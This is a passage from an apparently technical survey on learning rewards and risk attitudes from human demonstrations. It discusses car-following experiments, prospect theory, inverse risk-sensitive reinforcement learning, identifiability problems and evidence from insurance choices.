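When the costs are unknown too, Singh and colleagues write them as a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to the leader, with non-negative weights $c_h$ that add up to 1. The average cost now contains products $q_j c_h$ of two unknowns, which a linear program cannot include. So they treat each product as a single unknown $z_{jh}$ and narrow the set of possible matrices $z$ instead of the set of distributions.

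Suppose a driver gives braking a probability of 0.3, distance a weight of 0.4 and closeness a weight of 0.6. The products are:

| | Distance | Closeness | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps going | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| Leader brakes | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.3 |
| Column sum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

The weights and the probabilities each add up to 1, so each row sum is a probability and each column sum is a weight.

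This split is exact only if the matrix has rank one, that is, if its rows are all in the same proportion (here 2 to 3). For the driver, this means that the relative importance of distance and closeness does not depend on what the leader does. A matrix with rows (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.3) has the same row and column sums, but it describes a driver who cares about distance only when the leader keeps going. Splitting it would give the same probabilities and weights as before, which would not reproduce the behaviour it describes.

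The algorithm does not enforce rank one because a linear program can only search sets that contain every mixture of their members, and a mixture of two rank-one matrices usually has a higher rank. For example, one driver may be certain that the leader will keep going and care only about distance, while another is certain that it will brake and cares only about closeness. The average of their two rank-one matrices has rank two. The algorithm therefore keeps some matrices that correspond to no driver.

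Singh and colleagues suggest two checks. Each corner of the estimated set gives an estimate of the weights, and these estimates should be close together. Each corner should also be close to a rank-one matrix. The first check is not enough on its own, because the two matrices above give identical weights.

In a test on a simulated expert with three outcomes, three cost features and 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered near the true ones, and the estimated envelope was close to the true one. This test shows that the method can separate reward from risk attitude, but the conditions were favourable because the expert followed the model without error, the observer knew the right features, and the situations varied at random.

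In some situations, the observer can't separate weights from probabilities. In the example with the gap, the cost of distance arises only if the leader keeps going, and the cost of closeness only if it brakes. A driver who weights the two costs equally and gives braking a probability of 0.4 chooses a gap of 0.4. A driver who gives braking a probability of 0.3 and weights distance at 0.39 and closeness at 0.61 chooses the same gap. Only two of the four products of weight and probability affect the choice, so many values of the other two are consistent with it. To separate weights from probabilities, the observer needs features that matter under more than one outcome.

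### From one decision to continuous driving

In real driving, the leader keeps making new manoeuvres. Majumdar and colleagues split the time around each manoeuvre into a "prepare" phase before it and a "react" phase after it. Once the leader has chosen, nothing is uncertain until its next choice, so they learned the cost weights from the react phase with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. They then held the weights fixed and learned the risk envelope from the prepare phase.

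This separates the two unknowns because risk attitude has no effect on choices between certain outcomes. But it works only if drivers don't think about the next manoeuvre while reacting to the present one. The react phase lasted 1.7 of every 2 seconds in the game. If a nervous driver starts to drop back during that time, the method will attribute the caution to a penalty for closeness rather than to risk attitude.

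Singh and colleagues let the driver plan over two manoeuvres, which rules out the neat separation. The observer sees how the driver responds to the manoeuvre that happens, but not the driver's plans for the others. Because the optimality conditions depend on those hidden plans, the linear program becomes an intractable non-convex problem.

They replaced it with a likelihood method, which has four steps:

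1. Group the driver's recorded steering and acceleration into 15 typical sequences for the next 1.5 seconds and 5 for the 1.5 seconds after that.
2. Describe the risk envelope by a lowest and a highest probability for each of the leader's four manoeuvres.
3. Calculate the risk $\tau(u)$ of each sequence $u$, working backwards from the second manoeuvre and applying the risk measure at each one.
4. Adjust the cost weights and the eight probability bounds to make the observed sequences as likely as possible, assuming that the driver chooses sequence $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\tau(u)}$.

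Singh and colleagues' method tolerates imperfect driving and handles far more problems than the linear program. However, it no longer guarantees that the estimated envelope contains the true one, and Theorem 3 no longer applies. The likelihood is neither smooth nor concave, so the search may miss the best solution.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Ten people did the car-following task with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the leader did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres and their timing but not the probabilities. After a minute of practice in the simulator, each person drove for about a minute to provide training data and about another minute to test the predictions.

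The table gives the percentage by which the risk-sensitive model reduced prediction error compared with a risk-neutral model. The risk-neutral model had the same cost features and two-manoeuvre horizon, and it used the true probabilities.

| Participant | Distance to leader | Relative speed | Sideways position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | −2.7 |
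| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 21.4 |

For Participant 2, the driver who stayed about six car lengths back, the estimated envelope gave braking a probability between 0.5 and 0.85. When the gap fell below four car lengths, the risk-sensitive model correctly predicted braking with a probability of 0.89, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further. The risk-sensitive model did worse in a few segments, where it predicted braking too early or too little acceleration. The cars were five or six lengths apart in those segments, so these errors mattered less for safety.

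Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths. This driver's estimated envelope was narrow and had no clear bias, and the two models predicted the driving about equally well. Participant 5's envelope was almost the opposite of participant 2's, with a very low probability of braking and a wide range for acceleration.

The earlier game by Majumdar and colleagues, which used a joystick and five leader actions, also had ten participants. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance better for eight of them, by up to about 30%. For one participant, its error was twice that of the risk-neutral model, because the estimated envelope covered almost every possible distribution.

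These improvements were measured on driving that the models had not seen, so they do not come just from fitting the training data more closely. It is less clear that they come from risk aversion. Singh and colleagues say that the main risk came from the leader's changes of speed, and that the two models performed comparably for sideways movement, where the errors were small in absolute terms. Yet the average improvement is 11.0% for sideways position and 10.6% for distance. If the risk-sensitive model did better because it captured fear of a collision, the improvement should be smaller for sideways position than for distance. The leader's lane changes carried some risk too, but the risk-sensitive model's greater flexibility may also have reduced its errors in ways that have little to do with caution.

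### Could a different cost explain the same driving?

Singh and colleagues conclude that changing the costs alone is not enough to explain risk-sensitive driving. They base this on the weights each model assigned to the four features that mainly determine how closely a person follows.

| Feature | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
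|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer than 2.5 metres | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.188 |
| Farther than 2.5 metres | 0.517 | 0.559 | 0.635 | 0.231 |
| Difference in speed | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.186 | 0.317 |
| Abrupt acceleration | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

Three of participant 2's four weights are similar under the two models, but the weight on being too close differs by a factor of two. The paper nevertheless describes the weights as extremely similar, and infers that the risk measure must be responsible for the risk-sensitive model's better predictions. For participant 5, the risk-neutral model shifts weight from staying near the leader to avoiding contact, as one would expect if it had to explain caution through the costs. It still predicts this person's driving less well than the risk-sensitive model does.

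This shows that no choice of weights on these features did as well under risk neutrality, but a cost function with other features might. The cost of distance rises from a gap of 2.5 metres, where the cars are almost touching, and no feature penalises a gap of 10 or 15 metres for being uncomfortably small. The candidates therefore don't include a driver who simply prefers to stay six car lengths back, about 25 metres. With any weights, the model can explain most of such a gap only by what the leader might do next.

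The comparison would be fairer if the risk-neutral model had a feature for each driver's comfortable distance. If it then predicted participant 2's driving as well as the risk-sensitive model does, the data would not favour caution over a dislike of closeness as the explanation. If it still failed to predict when this participant brakes, the case for a risk measure would be stronger. Singh and colleagues chose the features by hand and left automatic selection to future work.

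Rawat and Rust (2026) make the same point about rewards in general in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer can always take the logarithm of each action's observed probability as its reward. This explains a noisy expert's behaviour perfectly, but it is usually not the expert's reward and can give wrong predictions when the dynamics change. In the driving game, the test minute had the same leader and the same probabilities as the training minute, so an incorrect split between costs and risk attitude could predict the test driving as well as the correct one.

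### Caution or a mistaken belief?

The risk-neutral model also had to use the true probabilities, while the risk-sensitive model could use others. A large gap may therefore mean that the driver has unusual values, is unusually cautious, or is risk-neutral but wrong about how often the leader brakes. A risk envelope that contains a single distribution describes the last case.

Suppose the true chance of braking in the gap example is 0.2. The table shows what three drivers would do in the original situation and in one where the driver loses an extra 1 if the leader keeps going.

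| Driver | Original situation | Extra cost if the leader keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the chance is 0.2, risk-neutral | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Believes the chance is 0.4, risk-neutral | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Knows the chance is 0.2, uses CVaR at level 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The mistaken driver and the cautious one choose the same gap in the original situation. They choose differently in the second because the mistaken driver always uses the same probability, while the cautious driver gives more weight to whichever outcome is worse. An observer can tell them apart only by seeing a situation in which braking is the better outcome.

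Participant 2's estimated range for the probability of braking, 0.5 to 0.85, does not include the true value of 0.3. A spectral risk measure applied to the true probabilities cannot produce such a range, because it never puts the risk below the average cost, so its envelope always contains the true distribution. For example, a bet that costs 1 unless the leader brakes has an average cost of 0.7, but the highest average cost in participant 2's envelope is only 0.5. Someone who knew the odds and was merely cautious would not value the bet at less than its average cost.

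Taken at face value, the envelope reflects a false belief about braking, and perhaps some caution. CVaR at level 0.35 would account for the upper end of the braking range, but it would allow both braking and acceleration any probability from 0 to 0.86, whereas the estimated range for acceleration was low and narrow. The lower end of the braking range may be wrong, though. Singh and colleagues attribute some of the model's errors for this participant to slight overfitting, and say that more training data would be needed to narrow the range. If the lower end were really below 0.3, caution could explain more of the behaviour.

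Participants had good reason to be unsure about the probabilities. A minute of driving contains about 40 manoeuvres, of which about 12 would be braking. Differences between drivers could come from attention, or from what each person expected of a car that the instructions described as an "erratic driver", but not from luck in what they saw, because everyone faced the same sequence. In the earlier joystick game, the leader slowed down with a probability of only 0.025, so a practice minute with 30 manoeuvres had a 47% chance of containing no slowdown.

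Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the game can be seen as a test of behaviour under unknown probabilities. The distinction between caution and a mistaken belief about the odds may not matter for predicting a driver in the same game. It matters if someone then tells the driver the true odds, because a mistaken driver should correct their driving and a cautious one may not. It also matters if a robot drives on the person's behalf, because the robot could adopt the person's caution but should not copy a false belief.

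Economists have long faced the same problem. According to Rawat and Rust, behaviour alone does not determine both rewards and beliefs, so economists usually assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. They call this assumption, known as rational expectations, strong. The alternative is to study cases in which the reward is known. For example, researchers have estimated professional tennis players' beliefs about their serves by setting the reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and by restricting the form the beliefs can take. Neither approach is available for the driving game, because the observer has to estimate the costs and has no independent measure of what the drivers believed.

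A simple control is to tell people the odds. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people online whether they would accelerate or stop at a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning a rental car late. Some questions gave no probability that the light would turn red, some stated it, and some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars. At every level of information, more people chose to stop than to accelerate. More also chose to stop when the chance of a red light was only 5%, even though accelerating then had the lower expected cost. Ignorance of the odds is therefore unlikely to explain all such caution. But people were answering a questionnaire, not driving, and some may dislike running a red light for reasons other than the ticket, which would again be a difference in reward rather than in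 risk attitude.

Recent work has not yet repeated the joint estimation with people who face known odds. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates reward weights and a risk attitude together from choices between robot movements, but the choices come from simulated users who know the probabilities. When those users are risk-sensitive, the joint method selects better actions than one that assumes they maximise expected reward. The paper measures success by the value of the selected actions, not by how close the estimated weights and risk attitude are to the true ones, and leaves tests with human subjects to future work.

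## What changes when the expert follows prospect theory?

An expert with a spectral risk measure is never attracted to risk, but one person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people actually choose. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) lists its four parts. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They become less sensitive to further changes as outcomes get farther from that point. Losses matter more to them than equal gains, and they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Each part gives the observer another possible explanation for the same choice.

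### The value and weighting functions

Let $x$ be the outcome minus the reference point. The value function is

$$v(x)=\begin{cases} x^{\alpha_+} & x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha_-} & x<0.\end{cases}$$

Exponents below 1 produce diminishing sensitivity, and a $\lambda$ above 1 produces loss aversion. The weight on a probability $p$ is

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\eta}}{\left(p^{\eta}+(1-p)^{\eta}\right)^{1/\eta}},$$

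where $\eta$ can differ between gains and losses. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) gives the values that Tversky and Kahneman found in 1992: 0.88 for both exponents, 2.25 for $\lambda$, and an $\eta$ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, the same person is risk-seeking in two of the following gambles and risk-averse in the other two.

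| Gamble | Average | Worth as much as a certain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of gaining 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 95% chance of gaining 100 | 95 | 77 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8 |
| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −83 |

The 1992 version is called cumulative prospect theory because it ranks the outcomes and applies $w$ to their cumulative probabilities. The best gain gets the weight $w(p_1)$, the second best gets $w(p_1+p_2)-w(p_1)$, and so on. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. If all outcomes are gains, this is rank-dependent utility.

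### Which parts can imitate each other?

Curvature and probability weighting can both produce caution, as in the earlier choice between a certain loss of 40 euros and a 16% chance of losing 100. Multiplying the exponent by any positive $k$ and replacing $w(p)$ with $w(p)^k$ preserves the ranking of all gambles that offer one gain or nothing. An observer who trusts the formula for $w$ could still separate the two, because $w^k$ does not have the same form, but the separation would then come from the formula rather than from the behaviour. Gambles with three outcomes separate them without relying on the formula, as in the example of the third courier.

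Loss aversion trades off against a difference in curvature between gains and losses. If the two exponents differ, the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the unit of reward. With exponents of 0.7 for gains and 0.9 for losses, a $\lambda$ of 2.25 in euros becomes 0.90 in cents, so the same person would appear loss-averse in euros but not in cents.

Moving the reference point turns gains into losses, which changes both curvature and loss aversion. The next table shows how an expert with the standard value function and no probability weighting compares a certain 50 with an even chance of 0 or 100.

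| Reference point | Value of the certain 50 | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | 28.8 | certain 50 |
| 50 | 0 | −19.5 | certain 50 |
| 100 | −70.4 | −64.7 | gamble |

An observer who wrongly assumed a reference point of 0 would explain the last choice by an exponent above 1.

When the reward is also unknown, one-off choices again reveal only the weights and a composite, here of the value function and the reward. If both value functions are otherwise linear, a reward of −10 for a collision with $\lambda=2$ is equivalent to a reward of −20 with $\lambda=1$. The observer may still be able to tell which outcomes the expert regards as losses, because the weighting changes at the reference point. With the standard parameter values, the worse outcome of an even gamble has a weight of 0.58 if both outcomes are gains and 0.45 if both are losses.

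Adding up rewards over time can let an observer distinguish loss aversion from a larger penalty. Suppose a trajectory contains the collision and a bonus of 15, and the expert applies $v$ to the return. The first expert would get a return of 5, so it prefers this trajectory to staying at home, which returns 0. The second would get −5, so it stays at home. The observer needs trajectories like this one, in which gains and losses offset each other.

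### Applying the value function to surprises

Planning for an expert who applies the full theory to the return is difficult. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it requires the whole distribution of returns and that the best policy may be random. For example, with the standard parameter values, a certain 10 and a 5% chance of 100 are each worth about 10 to the expert. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worth 10.4, because the expert overweights the resulting 2.5% chance of 100. An observer might mistake this random choice for an error.

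Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler model based on Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action in each state. After each step, it calculates how much better or worse things went than it expected:

$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

This surprise is called the temporal-difference error. The standard method changes $Q(s,a)$ in proportion to $y$, whereas Shen and colleagues change it in proportion to $v(y)$. The reference point is therefore what the agent expected. The estimates settle where good and bad surprises balance:

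$$\mathbb{E}[v(y)]=0.$$

Suppose an action pays 100 or nothing with equal chance, and the agent counts bad surprises double when it updates its estimate of the action's value. The estimate settles at 33.3, where a good surprise of 66.7 balances a bad one of 33.3 counted twice. The agent behaves as if the chance of winning were one third, although the model contains no probability weighting function.

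Because one function produces both value and weighting, the model cannot reproduce their usual shapes together. If good and bad surprises count equally and have the same exponent $\alpha$, the weight on the better of two outcomes is

$$\frac{p^{1/\alpha}}{p^{1/\alpha}+(1-p)^{1/\alpha}}.$$

With an exponent of 0.88, a 5% chance has a weight of 3.4%, whereas its weight in prospect theory is 13%. Overweighting small chances requires an exponent above 1, which implies increasing sensitivity, not diminishing sensitivity.

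Shen and colleagues fitted the model to 30 people playing a stock-market game. In each of 80 rounds, participants chose three times how much to invest, from 0 to 3 euros, and the amounts determined which stock came next. Seventeen people mainly followed the riskiest path, which also had the highest average return. Six mainly followed the safest path, which lost money on average, and seven had no clear preference.

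The model that applied the value function to surprises fitted much better than ordinary Q-learning, scoring 500 points lower on a measure that penalises extra parameters and on which lower is better. A model that applied the value function to each reward instead scored only 23 points lower than ordinary Q-learning.

Most people's fitted exponents were below 1 for both good and bad surprises, which Shen and colleagues consider consistent with prospect theory. These exponents are consistent with the theory's value function, but the formula above shows that they tend to underweight rare outcomes. The data also cannot separate loss aversion from a tendency to learn faster from bad news, because the same coefficients determine both.

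### Inferring the value function from behaviour

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from this model and infer the value function from demonstrations. They write $k_+$ and $k_-$ for the coefficients on good and bad surprises, so that $k_-/k_+$ takes the place of $\lambda$. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Guess the two coefficients and the two exponents.
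2. Repeat the risk-sensitive update until it settles on the long-run values $Q^*$.
3. Convert these values into a softmax policy, in which the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$.
4. Calculate how $Q^*$ would change if each parameter changed slightly.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the observed actions more likely, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is the main theoretical contribution. A parameter $\theta$ affects $Q^*$ directly through $v$ and indirectly through the values of later states. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the derivative of $Q^*(s,a)$ with respect to $\theta$, and $a'$ is the best action in the next state, then

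$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial v(y)}{\partial\theta}+v'(y)\big(\gamma\,\phi(s',a')-\phi(s,a)\big)\right]=0.$$

Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that, under smoothness conditions, the derivative exists for almost all parameter values and that a simple iteration finds it. The usual value function violates these conditions when an exponent is below 1 because its slope is infinite at zero, so they shift the function slightly to keep the slope finite. The search can still stop at a poor solution, so in the grid tests they run it from five random starting points and keep the best result.

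The observer must know the rewards, the dynamics and the reference point. Because the method does not estimate rewards, the task is utility learning with a different model of the expert. In the experiments, the observer also knows the discount factor (0.95) and the consistency of the expert's choices ($\beta=4$), although the method could in principle estimate both. Estimating the reference point is still an open question in Ratliff and Mazumdar's 2019 version.

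Even with so much known, behaviour cannot identify all four parameters. Doubling both $k_+$ and $k_-$ doubles $v$ everywhere, so the balance condition has the same solution and the policy does not change. An observer can learn at most the two exponents and the ratio $k_+/k_-$.

### Tests on a grid and on taxi prices

In the first test, simulated agents crossed a grid with one goal worth 1 and traps worth −1. Most other squares were worth 0.1, and some were worth −0.1. An agent moved in its chosen direction 93% of the time. Ratliff and Mazumdar gave the agents different value functions, which led to five different most likely paths, and sampled 1,000 trajectories from each agent.

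They measured success by the total variation distance between the true and learned policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of actions. Averaged over all states, this distance was between 0.015 and 0.047 for the usual value function and between 0.010 and 0.013 for the shifted one. The most likely path under the learned policy always matched the one under the true policy.

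A learned value function can be wrong even when its policy closely matches the expert's. Ratliff and Mazumdar also fitted an exponential function to an agent that had a prospect-theory value function. An exponential function cannot be risk-averse for good surprises and risk-seeking for bad ones, as the true function was. The average distance between the policies rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the exponential function still reproduced the most likely path, so an observer who saw only that path could not have noticed the difference.

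The second test concerned a passenger deciding whether to accept the current price of a ride or wait. Ratliff and Mazumdar estimated price changes and travel times in Washington, D.C., from Uber data. When the price was 2.2 times the normal fare, for example, it had a 55% chance of still being that high three minutes later. The passenger's satisfaction with the ride fell steadily the longer they waited, and they had to accept the current price after a fixed time.

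The average distance between true and learned policies was at most 0.013. Passengers who were more loss-averse accepted sooner. However, the passengers were simulated and the researchers chose the satisfaction function, so the test does not show whether a real passenger who accepts early is loss-averse or in a hurry. Separating these explanations would require estimating the reward too.

### Estimating rewards as well

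*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) does estimate rewards, for two simulated people leaving a room through different doors without colliding. The dynamics are deterministic, so each person is uncertain only about what the other will do. A level-1 person expects the other to give way, while a level-2 person expects the other to reason at level 1. Each person applies cumulative prospect theory at every step, with an exponent of 0.7 and an $\eta$ of 0.5.

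Probability weighting made level-1 people more careful, because they underestimated the high probability that the other would give way. It made level-2 people bolder, because they overestimated a low probability that the other would give way. An observer who is wrong about a person's beliefs can therefore misread their risk attitude.

From 100 pairs of trajectories, the algorithm estimated 25 location rewards for each person, the weighting parameter and the levels of reasoning. It identified the levels correctly in 86% of cases for one person and 92% for the other. The estimated rewards had correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 with the true ones, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a risk-neutral method.

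This comparison does not isolate the effect of risk attitude, because the risk-neutral method also ignored levels of reasoning and treated the other person's path as known in advance. The joint problem was also easier than the general one. All rewards were positive, so loss aversion had no effect, and the list of parameters to estimate did not include the exponent. With the exponent fixed, the observer cannot offset a change in curvature with a change in probability weighting.

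The joint learner that Tung and colleagues tested estimates more of prospect theory's parameters, including loss aversion. Its reward depends on five features of a robot's movement, such as its distance from pedestrians and the number of collisions. The simulated users had either Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values or more extreme ones, with a loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$ of 3. When the users instead maximised expected reward, the simpler learner chose better actions, because the extra parameters made learning less efficient.

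In this setting, the learner has some chance of separating loss aversion from a strong dislike of collisions, because $\lambda$ multiplies the value of any outcome below the reference point, with or without a collision. Each action's outcomes came from 50 simulated runs, so no event in the data had a probability below 2%. The experiment therefore cannot test how well the learner handles very rare accidents, where probability weighting matters most.

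### Can the parameters be recovered from choices?

Psychologists test this with parameter-recovery studies. They simulate choices from known parameters, estimate the parameters from those choices, and compare the estimates with the true values. *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2011) uses such a study to illustrate the advantages of estimating a whole group together, so that what is typical of the group helps to estimate each individual, instead of fitting each person separately. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical bayesian methods* (Balcombe and Fraser, 2025) continues this approach.

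Pooling reduces the effect of noise, but it cannot separate parameters that predict nearly the same choices. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* applies this point to cumulative prospect theory, where some parameter values are easier to recover than others, and how well one parameter can be recovered depends on the other parameters.

The trade-off between loss aversion and curvature shows why. Suppose people say how large a gain they would need to accept a 50-50 gamble between that gain and a given loss, and suppose the two outcomes have equal decision weights.

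| Possible loss | Gain needed if $\lambda=2.25$ and both exponents are 0.88 | Gain needed if $\lambda=1$ and the exponents are 0.8 for gains and 0.96 for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 126 | 109 |
| 100 | 251 | 251 |
| 200 | 503 | 577 |

The first person is strongly loss-averse and the second has a $\lambda$ that implies no loss aversion, but they give the same answer for a loss of 100 and similar answers for the other two losses. If answers vary by 15%, we cannot tell these people apart with only a few questions. Assuming equal exponents would remove the ambiguity, but we would then wrongly infer that the second person is loss-averse. Asking about a much wider range of losses would help more.

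Experiments also have to establish the reference point. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, estimated the full set of parameters from students who faced real payments and losses. A majority behaved as if they looked at the net payment and ignored its presentation as a loss. Someone who behaves this way treats receiving 50 and then losing 20 as a gain of 30. An analyst who coded it as a loss of 20 would fit the wrong part of the value function.

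### Evidence from insurance choices

The best evidence that real choices can separate curvature from probability distortion comes from insurance. In *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013) studied 4,170 American households that bought car and home insurance from the same company. Each household chose three deductibles, the amounts it would pay itself on a claim, for car collisions, other damage to the car and the home. The researchers knew the prices of all the options and estimated each household's probability of a claim from more than a million annual records for each type of policy.

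They wrote $\Omega(\mu)$ for the weight that a household gives to a claim with probability $\mu$, and $r$ for the curvature of its utility of money. A household with premium $p$ and deductible $d$ has utility

$$-\big[p+\Omega(\mu)d\big]-\frac r2\Big[(1-\Omega(\mu))p^2+\Omega(\mu)(p+d)^2\Big].$$

Suppose a household with a 5% chance of a claim pays a premium of 200 dollars for insurance with a 1,000-dollar deductible, and would pay up to 50 dollars more to reduce the deductible to 500. Its utility may have no curvature while it treats the 5% chance as 10%, or it may treat the chance correctly and have a utility curvature of 0.00222. In the first case, it would pay up to another 25 dollars to reduce the deductible to 250, but in the second it would pay only 18.61. Curvature makes large losses disproportionately bad, so the value of protection falls faster as the possible loss shrinks. Choices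 involving a third deductible can therefore distinguish the two explanations, provided that prices vary for reasons unrelated to the household's risk attitude.

Barseghyan and colleagues estimated the weights without assuming a formula such as Tversky and Kahneman's. Households weighted a 2% chance of a claim as 8.3%, a 5% chance as 11.1% and a 10% chance as 15.6%. The estimated curvature of utility was 0.00064. When the researchers required the weights to equal the probabilities, the estimate rose to 0.0129, twenty times as much. An observer who wrongly assumes expected utility overestimates the curvature in the same way.

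The next table shows how much these estimates imply a household with a $200 premium would pay to reduce its deductible from $1,000 to $500.

| Chance of a claim | Risk-neutral | Estimated weights and curvature | Curvature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 57 | 34 |
| 5% | 25 | 75 | 75 |
| 10% | 50 | 104 | 131 |

The two risk-averse models predict the same payment when the chance of a claim is 5%. At other probabilities their predictions differ, and those of the model without distortion depend too strongly on the chance of a claim. Barseghyan and colleagues found that distortion alone fits significantly better than curvature alone, although both contribute.

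It is harder to say what causes the distortion. Loss aversion relative to current wealth cannot explain it, because every outcome of an insurance choice is then a loss. The researchers also tested loss aversion relative to expectations, in which

$$\Omega(\mu)=\mu+\Lambda\,\mu(1-\mu).$$

Choosing $\Lambda$ to match the weight at 2% gives a weight of 39% at 10%, far above the estimated 15.6%. A model of disappointment, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than the gamble's certain equivalent, fails for the same reason, giving 33%. The surprise-based model also has this problem when $v$ consists of two straight lines, because its balance condition then gives exactly the weights of the disappointment model.

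But a mixture of loss aversion and probability weighting can fit the data. Barseghyan and colleagues reported in an early draft that loss aversion was "nonexistent". In their June 2011 draft and the published version, they concluded instead that the data cannot separate loss aversion from probability weighting without strong assumptions about the form of each. The data also cannot separate probability weighting from a mistaken belief about the chance of a claim, which is the same problem as in the driving experiment.

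### Measuring utility without knowing the weights

The trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe introduced in 1996, turns Wakker's way of comparing utility differences into a series of questions. The observer keeps the probabilities fixed and varies the outcomes, so the unknown weights cancel.

Suppose an expert has the value function $v(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and gives the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of 0.4. The observer knows neither fact. The observer asks what amount, paired with 36, would be as good as an even chance of 100 or 64. The expert answers 169. The observer then replaces 100 with 169 and asks again, and the expert answers 256. The two answers imply

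$$0.4\,[v(169)-v(100)] = 0.6\,[v(64)-v(36)] = 0.4\,[v(256)-v(169)].$$

The middle expression is the same both times, so the step from 100 to 169 has the same value as the step from 169 to 256, whatever the weights. Another question gives 361, and the observer now has a scale of equal steps in value.

The observer can then use this value scale to find the probability weights. Since 169 is halfway in value between 100 and 256, the observer looks for the probability $q$ at which the expert is indifferent between a certain 169 and a gamble that pays 256 with probability $q$ and 100 otherwise. The expert gives this probability a weight of 0.5.

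Errors accumulate with this method because each answer becomes part of the next question. The outcomes that the observer varies must all stay on the same side of the reference point and keep their rank relative to the other outcomes, or the weights will change. The observer must also be able to adjust these outcomes freely, which is easy when they are amounts of money but hard when learning from demonstrations.

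When the expert's reward is unknown, the scale measures only the composite $v(r)$, so separating the reward from the curvature of $v$ still requires something like a sum of rewards over time.

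## Do errors in the expert's choices help or hinder?

People who face the same choice twice often choose differently. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, cites experiments since 1951 in which participants switched between the same two gambles, sometimes within minutes. Most methods allow for this with the softmax model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which the expert takes better actions more often:

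$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\nu}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\nu}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\nu$ is the noise level. The expert always takes the best action as $\nu$ approaches zero, and the choices become random as $\nu$ grows.

### How errors reveal differences in value

Taking the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)}{\nu}.$$

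If the noise level is 10 and the expert takes one action 88% of the time and the other 12%, the first action is worth about 20 more. An expert who never erred would reveal only that the first action is worth more, not how much more.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that an observer can learn everything about the reward from an expert who makes errors but nothing from one who doesn't. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and the other has a reward of 1, 2 or 3. An expert who never errs always takes the second action, so the observer cannot tell which reward it has. A softmax expert with a noise level of 2 takes it 62%, 73% or 82% of the time for rewards of 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

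Cao and colleagues derive the softmax policy from an expert who maximises reward plus $\nu$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The log ratio then gives differences in long-run value, not in immediate reward. They say that many methods tacitly equate the two, which amounts to assuming that the expert ignores the future.

When the expert is risk-averse, $Q$ can represent expected utility. The log ratios then measure the composite of utility and reward, $u = U\circ r$, but do not show how to separate $U$ from $r$. An observer could already recover $u$ from errorless choices between lotteries.

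### One frequency, two risk attitudes

Errors also create a new ambiguity, even when the observer knows the rewards. Suppose an expert chooses between 40 for sure and an even chance of 100 or 0. The expert has the exponential utility function $U(x)=(1-e^{-\beta x})/\beta$ and applies the softmax rule to expected utilities with a noise level of 10.

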